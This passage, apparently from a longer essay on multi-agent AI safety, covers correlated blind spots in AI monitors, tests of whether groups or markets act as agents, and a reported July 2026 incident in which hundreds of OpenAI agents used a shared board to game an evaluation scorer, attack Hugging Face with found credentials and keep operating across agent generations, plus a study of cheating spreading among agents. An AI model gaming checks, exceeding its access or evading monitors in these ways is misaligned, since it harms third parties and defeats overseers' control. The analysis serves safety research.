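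The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gives an invented example in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). A bank's five fraud-detection agents are all versions of one model. Fraudsters find a pattern of language that the model misreads, and all five agents let the fraudulent transactions through. The system reports high confidence because the agents agree, and the fraud continues until human auditors notice it. The institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement about an ambiguous or novel case as a possible warning sign.

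Using models from different companies helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

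Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much evidence agreement between AI judges provides in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had the judges pick the better of two responses and calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The average correlation was 0.21 for ten judges made from five open-weight models. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, each choosing correctly more than 90% of the time, but their errors were more correlated, at 0.56.

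The shared flaw in the monitor example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, so the example can be compared with these results. The table assumes that each monitor misses 10% of faults and that all of the correlation comes from a single flaw that stops every monitor from detecting faults.

| Correlation between monitors' misses | Where it comes from | Faults that all five miss |
|---|---|---|
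| 0 | Full independence | 0.001% |
| 0.21 | Ten open-weight judges | 2.2% |
| 0.47 | The shared flaw in the example | 5% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models | 5.9% |

These figures put leading models much nearer to the shared-flaw case than to independence. The comparison is rough, since picking the better response is a different task from spotting faults. Hossain and colleagues also stress that different patterns of error can produce the same correlation. If only some of the monitors share each blind spot, all five will miss a fault less often than the table implies. But the rate at which all five miss a fault could be many times lower than in the table and still be far above one in 100,000.

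The result can also be expressed as the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *r*, that number is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). It is about 3.5 for the ten open-weight judges and about 1.4 for the three leading models. At a correlation of 0.56, it would stay below 1.8 however many judges were added.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain why the leading models fail together. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the open-weight models' errors, and the correlation between leading models barely changed on their main test. They don't know what causes the correlation. Using a different type of AI judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind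 of AI judge, though some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

An even higher figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it appears. If two good forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points in the same direction, even if neither made a mistake.

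Adding weaker open-weight models to leading ones made the judges' errors more independent. The errors of a leading model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the group from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

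That matters less for monitoring, where a majority vote is often the wrong rule. The calculation with five monitors assumes that one alarm is enough, and Drexler similarly wants a variety of critics, any one of which could expose a bad answer. Under that rule, adding a weak monitor with unusual blind spots can only increase the number of faults caught, but each added monitor can also raise false alarms. If five independent monitors each raise a false alarm in 2% of harmless cases, somebody has to investigate nearly 10% of those cases.

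Drexler worried mainly about collusion, in which systems deliberately help each other deceive people. He argued that collusion is fragile if there are many systems with different roles and information, and if they keep no memory from one problem to the next. These precautions make sense against systems that have to coordinate, but systems with a shared blind spot can all make the same mistake independently. Real diversity among the systems helps most against shared blind spots, but it is also the hardest of Drexler's conditions to get from today's leading models.

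Diversity can also disappear once agents start talking to each other. In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, four agents spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up.

### What the view has to show against the other three

Drexler still thinks somebody will probably build a general agent with open-ended goals unless others actively prevent it. To refute the first view, holders of the fourth therefore have to show both that AI services would be enough and that a world full of them could restrain such an agent. Drexler hopes very capable services would help with this, and they might, but an agent trying to get past its monitors would only need to find one blind spot they all share.

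Systems that are independent enough to check one another also tend to be harder to shut down together. If a thousand services run on one developer's servers and use the same model, the developer can stop them all with a single decision, but the services are likely to make the same mistakes. Using models from ten developers may reduce that overlap, but then all ten have to agree to stop the services. Limits on each service reduce the need for a general shutdown but don't remove this trade-off.

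If groups of AI systems can become agents, spreading AI across many systems keeps it controllable only if limits on the members also limit the group. Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Hyland and colleagues recognise that an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, could become what they want to avoid if it had unrestricted information and authority. They would give orchestrators narrow mandates, have several of them check each other, and refer safety-critical decisions to people or certified systems. These measures could stop a staffing agent from endlessly replacing the members of a project, provided that no other member can take over the staffing.

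The third view may be the hardest to answer, because Drexler agrees with much of it. He says that an economy of AI services would show "tropisms", tendencies that resemble goals in the way a plant's growth towards light does. For example, people keep software they find valuable, so it persists even if nothing in it is trying to survive. Drexler warns against treating such tendencies as the will of an agent. But Critch doesn't attribute a will to the production web either, and people still lose control in his story.

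To answer Critch, holders of the fourth view have to show that owners and regulators can change the competitive pressure as well as act on particular firms. If bounded systems do less with the same computing power, a firm gains an advantage by dropping the limits, so their own proposals add to that pressure. As in the growth example, much depends on the size of the advantage.

Separate owners don't guarantee independent decisions, either. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm couldn't count on the other nineteen to correct the mistake.

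Tomašev and colleagues propose market rules that would apply to every participant. Agents would trade in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and people would check important outputs before they took effect outside it. Audits, reputation systems and regulation would add further layers of protection. Tomašev and colleagues say the arrangement would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. Five layers of AI monitoring would probably not meet that condition. A combination of AI monitors, human auditors and fixed spending limits has a better chance of meeting it, because a spending limit shares no training data with the agent it restricts.

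Reputation and liability also depend on identity. An agent that can change its name can escape its record, and one operator can pose as many independent agents to win a vote or inflate a rating. A company can prevent this fairly easily among its own agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, prevention is harder when several organisations share a platform, and harder still on the open internet, where no central authority sets the rules. A platform can ban an agent whose owner it can't find, but the ban has no effect on other platforms.

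## How to test whether a group or a market has goals

People argue about whether a network of AI agents or a market can want something, but they seldom say what evidence would show that it doesn't. List and Pettit set out conditions for being a group agent but don't explain how to measure whether a group meets them. Researchers have recently proposed two kinds of test for groups of AI agents. For more than a century, economists have asked when a market behaves like a single person.

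### Replacing the group with one decision-maker

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond propose a test based only on behaviour. It compares a detailed model of the group, which includes each member's possible actions and goals, with a simple model that has a single decision-maker with a single goal. The tester changes something in the detailed model, such as a member's preferences or the effect of an action, and makes the corresponding change in the simple one. If the simple model correctly predicts what the group does after every such change, the group counts as an agent with that goal.

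A test of whether a group has a goal must include changes in the group's circumstances. Many goals fit a record of what the group has already done, but a claim about its goal is also a claim about what it would have done in other circumstances.

The first example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train AI systems by reward. It splits the learner into a critic and an actor. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and aims only to predict accurately. The actor picks the action that the critic rates highest, so neither part aims at the reward itself.

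Suppose a good outcome earns a reward 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Action A leads to the good outcome 30% of the time, and action B does so 60% of the time. An accurate critic rates A at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 and B at 0.58, so the actor chooses B. If A then starts leading to the good outcome 80% of the time, the critic's rating of A rises to 0.74, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor and critic together choose as this single agent would, however these probabilities change, so the pair counts as an agent that pursues reward.

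The proof explains something that had puzzled researchers. A standard method for finding an agent's incentives, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world, but the pair does have one. Someone who inspected the parts one at a time could approve both and miss the incentive they have together.

However, the simple model contains no critic, so it can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If the tampered critic always gives A the top rating, the actor will keep choosing A and the pair will no longer pursue reward. A group can therefore behave like one agent under some changes but not others, and an operator who wants to stop it should look for changes that make it stop behaving like one agent.

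### A rock, a thermostat and a thousand thermostats

Without a further condition, a rock would pass the test. We can describe a rock as perfectly rational by assuming it is indifferent between all outcomes, since lying still is then as good a choice as any. This description is never wrong, but it doesn't help us predict anything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its policy, its rule for acting on what it observes, differs between at least two situations.

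A thermostat reacts to the temperature, but it doesn't meet this condition. Suppose someone swaps the wires so that its signal for heating turns on the air conditioning. The thermostat will keep sending that signal as the room gets colder, because its rule hasn't changed. A person who wanted to be warm would soon try the other setting. We can tell resistance from mere persistence in the same way, by changing the method of shutdown.

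They also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. Suppose every member follows a fixed rule, as a thermostat does. Suppose also that the simple model keeps all the information that the group's decision depends on, and that every change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one. Then the group follows a fixed rule too, so it isn't a non-trivial agent, however complicated its behaviour looks. The condition about information matters because a model that lumps different situations together can make a group seem to change its rule when only the mix of situations has changed.

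It is unclear how much this result rules out for AI agents. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it runs, so in one sense it is like a thermostat, with a single rule that determines its next action from its input so far. But if someone tells it about the swapped wires, it will probably adapt. Whether that counts as a new policy or the old policy applied to a new observation depends on how the modeller distinguishes the two.

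A group whose members share a goal may also fail the test. In a version of one of the paper's examples, two agents want to run a project together. They score 2 if both move to a new server, 1 if both stay on the old one, and 0 if they separate. If both are on the old server, neither gains by moving alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both would always move, so the simple model makes the wrong prediction if they stay. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both move and the pair passes. Whether a group is one agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about each other, and this reasoning may be easier for copies of the same AI model.

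### Measuring how far a country acts as one

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured degrees of group agency in a simulation. In it, 1,000 citizens are divided among five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but dislike total world pollution. The simulation then changes how much individual citizens benefit, as a tax or a campaign might. They tested whether an observer could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences.

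The researchers compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments between citizens make it best for everyone to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random-dictator rule, the country picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. The baseline in the table always predicts that the outcome will stay as it was before any change.

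| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error when each country is one agent | Effect of the one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% less error |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% less error |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% more error |

Under the first rule, the one-agent model is mathematically exact. The remaining 5% comes from the neural network, which had to learn how changes in citizens' preferences alter the country's. Median voting does nearly as well. The random-dictator result is the most instructive, because the country doesn't behave like an agent even though a perfectly rational person makes every decision. Its preferences depend on who won the lottery, whereas the other two rules combine the citizens' preferences in a fixed way.

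This was an easy case for median voting, though. The citizens' preferences came from fairly narrow ranges, and the countries were choosing a single number. Each citizen had a favourite level and liked other levels less the further they were from it. When everyone's preferences follow this pattern, majority votes can't contradict each other.

### When the order of votes decides

Majority votes can form a cycle when the members' preferences conflict in certain ways. In the earlier vote on whether to run, pause or stop, each option lost to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the group votes on two of the options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which option wins.

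| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run or pause | Run | Run or stop | Stop |
| Pause or stop | Pause | Pause or run | Run |
| Stop or run | Stop | Stop or pause | Pause |

The group could vote on Monday to shut down and on Tuesday to continue, without any member changing its mind. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results.

An outside observer could easily misread such a group. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) calculates that two thirds of the pooled choices would favour running over pausing, and two thirds pausing over stopping, but only one third running over stopping. Someone who attributed these choices to a single agent would conclude that it was confused, even though all three members are consistent. If a program always sets the same order, the group's decisions will be stable, and a one-agent model might predict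 them well until somebody changes the program.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

The causal test needs a model of how each member decides, which is hard to get when the members are large language models. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a statistical test that needs only a record of what the agents did.

Ten agents play a game in which each guesses a whole number, and the ten guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many agents are playing. After each round they are told only whether the total was "too high" or "too low". If all ten always guessed the same number as each other, their total would be a multiple of ten, so they could never hit a target of 503. They would also tend to overshoot together in one direction and then the other. To win, some agents have to change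 their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also had a name, an age, an occupation, a personality and values. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

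The main measure is synergy, meaning information that the parts provide together but not separately. For example, if you toss two coins and want to know whether they match, seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives you the answer. Redundancy is the opposite case, in which each part provides the same information. In the game, two agents' current guesses are synergistic if together they help predict what comes next in a way that neither guess does alone.

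| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy above chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents with distinct, lasting roles | Little beyond noise | More | Most |
| Three agents' guesses help predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |

The agents took the personas seriously. One of them appealed to its experience of corralling cattle as a reason to start near the middle.

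The instruction to think about others made the groups more organised, but the three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better, presumably because agents have to work toward the same goal while doing different things. Three other models gave broadly similar results. Agents running on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept overshooting, and Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning about how to coordinate.

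These results are for hundreds of groups taken together. In one of the synergy tests, only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce, and the strong result came from pooling all the groups. So the method can show that groups of a certain kind tend to have synergy, but it would be hard to use on a particular network that somebody was worried about.

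The experiment also provides no evidence that the group had a goal of its own, because the rules gave every agent the same aim. Any member's instructions are enough to explain what the group was trying to do. Riedl warns against reading much into synergy, which also appears in very simple systems, such as models of how contagion spreads.

### What a claim of emergence has to specify

Riedl and Rosas (2026) want to make this kind of measurement the standard in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, which counts anything surprising a team does as emergent, and it allows claims of emergence to be refuted.

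But the theory doesn't determine what the parts are, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to measure redundancy. The choice of redundancy measure alone can change how much synergy we find. If we toss two coins again, learning whether both landed heads provides 0.81 bits of information. The synergy is 0.50 bits if we use a common definition of redundancy, the information provided by the less informative coin. Another measure in the paper gives 0.31 bits, because it counts only what someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either individual coin. A full calculation also becomes unmanageable with six or more parts, so some of the measures in the guessing game covered only pairs or triplets of agents. Those measures would miss coordination that requires larger groups.

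Riedl and Rosas rank evidence of synergy in five steps, from weakest to strongest: detecting it, locating it, showing what causes it, controlling it and predicting it. The guessing game reaches the fourth step, because changing the prompt changed how the groups coordinated. Data from a network that nobody has intervened in usually supports only the first two steps, and synergy in that data doesn't show what an intervention would do.

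The synergy test and the causal test can also disagree. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts provide only redundant information. A thousand copies that all resisted a shutdown in the same way would therefore show little or no synergy, but a model with one decision-maker might predict them very well. A finding of no synergy therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about a network of copies. Conversely, agents can coordinate in complicated ways without any single goal that explains what they do.

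*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, is more sceptical about measuring goals at all. It argues that behavioural tests run into insurmountable ambiguities about what a goal is, and that causal diagrams fail to capture anything more complex than toy examples. The objection to causal diagrams fits the research so far, which has used toy examples such as two-part learners and simulated voters. The ambiguity about what a goal is may matter less here, because a test for one narrow aim, such as staying in operation, doesn't need a general theory of goals.

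### Whether a market can want something

Critch advises against treating agent-agnostic processes as agents, and economics partly supports this advice for markets. Economists often model millions of consumers as one "representative" consumer. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argues that this is usually unjustified, even if every real consumer is perfectly rational.

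*New Developments in Aggregation Economics* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2011) explains that a market can behave like a single consumer, whoever has the money, only if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way, however rich they are. Suppose Ann spends 10 cents of each extra dollar on electricity and Bob spends 40. If we move $100 from Ann to Bob, together they buy $30 more electricity, although prices and their total income haven't changed. A single consumer with that income would have had no reason to buy more. In 1953 and 1961, the economist W. M. Gorman worked out what this condition requires of people's preferences. Data on household spending contradict this condition, and *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) says that Gorman's representative consumer "almost never exists".

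A market need not inherit consistency from its members. Excess demand is the amount of a good that people want at a given price minus the amount they already have. Sonnenschein (1972) showed in *Market Excess Demand Functions* that, over a range of prices, total excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial curve, even if every consumer is rational. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu soon extended the result. Kirman explains that only three properties carry over from individuals to the total: demand changes smoothly with prices, what people want to buy is worth as much as what they have to sell, and only relative prices matter. Consistent choice does not carry over, so a market may choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available.

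Markets can still have stable preferences. Chiappori and Ekeland think economists took the result too far in concluding that the theory of markets has no testable implications. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev describe a middle case, in which incomes are fixed and the way each buyer divides their spending doesn't depend on their income. Such a market behaves exactly like one consumer, but that consumer's preferences depend on how income is distributed among the buyers.

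For example, suppose households always spend 20% of their income on electricity and data-centre owners always spend 60%. If households have three quarters of the total income, the market as a whole spends 30% on electricity. If their share falls to one quarter, it spends 50%. Neither group's preferences have changed, but the market as a whole appears to prefer electricity more than before. A shift in income from workers to the owners of AI systems would change the market's apparent preferences in the same way. A model that treated the market as a single agent and was fitted to data from before the shift would make the wrong predictions after it.

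Kirman applies the same criticism to economic policy. A representative consumer who fits the data before a new rule may not fit afterwards, because the rule affects people differently. He cites a study of a proposal to make share prices less volatile by limiting how much investors can borrow. The limits would affect only some investors, so they would change the representative investor, and predictions based on the original one would be misleading.

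A representative consumer whose choices always match the economy's total purchases can still have different preferences from the people it represents. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another and every person in the economy prefers the second. This is possible because the representative's preferences are based on total purchases, which don't show who gets what. So even if "the market wants growth" were a good prediction, growth might not make anybody in the market better off.

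The difficulty also arises with attitudes to risk. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a group's attitude usually differs in kind from its members'. For example, two agents might share a reward, one with a risk aversion of 0.2 and the other 0.8, on a scale where 0 means indifference to risk. Each agent's risk aversion is the same at every level of reward. If the pair gives both agents equal weight, its combined risk aversion is 0.76 at a reward of 0.01, 0.50 at a reward of 1 and 0.24 at a reward of 100. Someone who tested the pair only with small rewards would greatly overestimate its caution with large ones.

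On some digital currency exchanges, a program holds a pool of assets and sets prices by formula. *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) finds that the combined behaviour of several traders in such a market need not fit any single set of preferences, so AI agents that traded there wouldn't automatically form one agent.

### What would show that a group resists shutdown

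Neither the simulated countries nor the guessing game involved a shutdown. Researchers could apply the same methods to a shutdown, but with each method they would have to find something more specific than coordination.

| Method | What it would need to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model of the group | One decision-maker that prefers the group to keep running predicts its response to new shutdown methods, even after the operator replaces any one member | The response is the same whatever the method, or it ends when one member goes |
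| Information measures | After stop orders given at random, the members' actions together predict whether the group survives, in a way that no member's actions do alone | A restart script or a single member predicts survival equally well |
| Model of a market | One set of preferences predicts behaviour before and after a change in the rules or in who has the money, and includes a preference for staying in operation | Firms close as soon as closing pays better |

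In the earlier project with a hundred agents, one agent replaces any that stop. Besides varying the method of shutdown and removing this staffing agent, an operator could give the project's work to another team. If the group then stops without trouble, it wanted the work done and had resisted only because a shutdown would have interrupted the work. If it keeps running and evading the operator when there is nothing left to do, a preference for its own survival becomes a much better explanation.

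The second row has to be interpreted differently for copies. They might all resist in the same way, so that one copy's actions predict the outcome as well as all the copies' actions together. That result would be evidence against synergy but not against resistance, so the operator would have to rely on the causal test.

To test a market, a government could offer its firms slightly more than their expected profits to close. If they accept, they were running only for the profit. New firms might open to serve their customers, and the government would have to pay them too, so the market could be very expensive to stop. But that expense wouldn't show that the market was resisting. To show resistance, somebody would have to find the market as a whole giving up profit to stay open, in a way that the aims of particular firms and their owners don't explain.

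## What groups of AI agents have done together

Nobody has applied these tests to a large group of AI agents that formed without anyone planning it. The best evidence about such a group comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be working alone cooperated for days to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

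### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specific flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text as proof. Many of the tasks, perhaps 30–40%, were accidentally impossible because the flaw didn't give access to the text.

On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

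The agents soon worked out how to produce the required text for any task without doing it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and fail them for cheating. From then on, they spent most of their effort trying to mislead the scorer. Some hoped to learn how the scorer worked from private data at Hugging Face, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack on the company.

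As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the text they already had. Hundreds of agents had based the whole project on the same mistake, much like the monitors that all miss the same fault.

### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it notes on the work so far, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

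While it was active, the coordinator sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and dropped to about 5% by July 11. That is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but other agents sent most of the assignments even at its peak. The coordinator also didn't start or lead the attack on Hugging Face. The founder asked whether anyone had credentials for the site, another agent found some, and several others took charge once the attack began, assigning agents to separate "lanes".

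The agents also developed rules for sharing things. A "hold" meant others should leave something alone, a "veto" blocked a proposal, and some shared files had an owner who alone could change them. In one team, the owner of an important file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another member had a spare copy but worried that restoring it would break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent asked the board for permission to email a real person for access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of an outsider, and the first dropped the idea, although both were using a system that agents had broken into.

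The rules often failed. One agent gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another placed a hold on shared work and later found that somebody had overwritten it anyway. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages so that others could check who had written them.

The agents organised themselves more than anyone had asked them to, but most of this organisation kept them from getting in each other's way, as traffic rules do for drivers going to different places. Agents giving up their own goals for a collective goal would be a better sign that one existed.

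### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents made sacrifices for the group. The group wanted to run experiments that could crash the agent carrying them out, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One volunteer announced its test, promised to report back and sent no further messages. Ten minutes later, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent had agreed to an experiment but tried to postpone it, and a peer urged it to keep its word because the result could "save hundreds". The agent appears to have gone ahead. This behavior is close to the opposite of peer-preservation, in which a model protects another from being shut down.

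It is less clear how much the volunteers gave up, because many had already seen the answer to their task and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing its task, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, the agent loses 0.01 expected passes and the others gain 2, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/200 of its own. If its chance of passing were 50%, that threshold would be 1/4. Volunteering with almost nothing to lose therefore shows that the agents cared somewhat about their peers, but not that they put the group first. The agent that invented one type of experiment cancelled its own just before finishing because it thought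 the risk to its task was too high.

The reasons agents gave for joining the attack also mostly concerned their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the model could assign an agent more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
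| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are even roughly right, most of the agents that joined were trying to get something that seemed likely to help them pass.

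### When the members stopped

The board was interrupted twice, which is the closest thing to a test of whether the group could outlast its members. Agents used an earlier board in June. On July 6, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI replaced the system that held it, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its experiments the next day, and by the evening of July 8 new agents had created two more boards. The founder of the larger one didn't know about the other.

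The board reappeared because the agents shared a tendency that produced the same result when OpenAI put them in the same situation. The new agents had neither the old messages nor any memory of them, so no plan carried over from one group to the next, and no one was trying to restore the board.

The second interruption came at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. All eleven agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect that some outside process killed the agents. Activity fell sharply, and the attack had mostly died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Some of those that lost access waited or told the board about it.

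Many ordinary members stopped at the same moment as the leaders, and those who remained had less reason to continue the attack because it had turned up little about the scorer. It is therefore unclear whether the group could have functioned without its leaders.

The agents continued other work. On July 13, another agent became an important coordinator, and the group returned its attention to OpenAI's own systems. Agents began signing their messages that day, after the earlier coordinators had gone. A later set of agents found the board and started signing their messages too. The investigators didn't pursue this because it happened after the period they had agreed to cover. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents handed their efforts on to two later generations, which operated undetected for weeks.

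Forward Future's *OpenAI accidentally created a machine institution* describes the outcome as a "durable organization" with enough continuity to survive the loss of its members. The description fits the board, its files and its customs. It is harder to say whether a goal also survived, because newcomers can adopt a group's customs for their own purposes.

### Group agent, shared incentive or trained cooperation

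OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists its alignment lessons under headings about reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading) and persistence. On this reading, many agents had the same incentive to cheat and found that they could do it better together. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, cites OpenAI's figure that 93% of the agents' discussion on the board related to the hardest 22% of tasks. This supports the reading, because a group with its own aim would have had less reason to concentrate on the tasks its members couldn't do.

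Training may explain why the agents were so helpful. A shared incentive doesn't, because selfish agents would have let others take the risks, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Forlini reports that OpenAI trains its agents to talk to each other, and that unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training". A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that is used to accepting work from another agent might treat a stranger's assignment on a message board as an instruction. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

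Cotra, speaking personally, found the incident much more alarming than the phrase "reward hacking" suggests. Compared with the cases known six months earlier, Cotra felt that it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, because so many agents had worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs. Cotra fears that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and recruit newer, more capable models. The group wouldn't have to be an agent for this to happen, because it would be enough for each new set of agents to find the operation and decide to join, as most of those that found the board during the attack did.

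The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from this and other cases that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across instances. That seems especially relevant to a group made up almost entirely of copies of one model. The foundation also suggests that "rogue swarms may tend to have ambitious goals". This incident is weaker evidence for that, because most of the agents were trying to pass a test, even though their methods were very ambitious.

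A shared incentive and a trained habit of cooperating explain nearly everything the investigators describe. Grinbaum also seems right that the collective had less agency than a corporation. For example, one line of experiments lapsed after July 9 and resumed only when the main coordinator took an interest in it. A group agent should have kept pursuing a useful project whoever was in charge. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the agents solvable tasks, or let them all pass, and see whether the group carried on. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

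The investigators also warn that their account may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, and about 7% of them contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions.

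### Cheating that spreads by example

One agent justified continuing the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how much the second reason, that peers are doing it, affects agents' behavior. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test, and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Vaid ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The results in the table are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

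| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The label matters a lot, which suggests that agents took acceptance as permission to cheat. But a third of them cheated even after the reviewer had caught nearly every cheat, perhaps because the rejected code still showed them how.

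Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw only the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating, compared with 30% without warnings.

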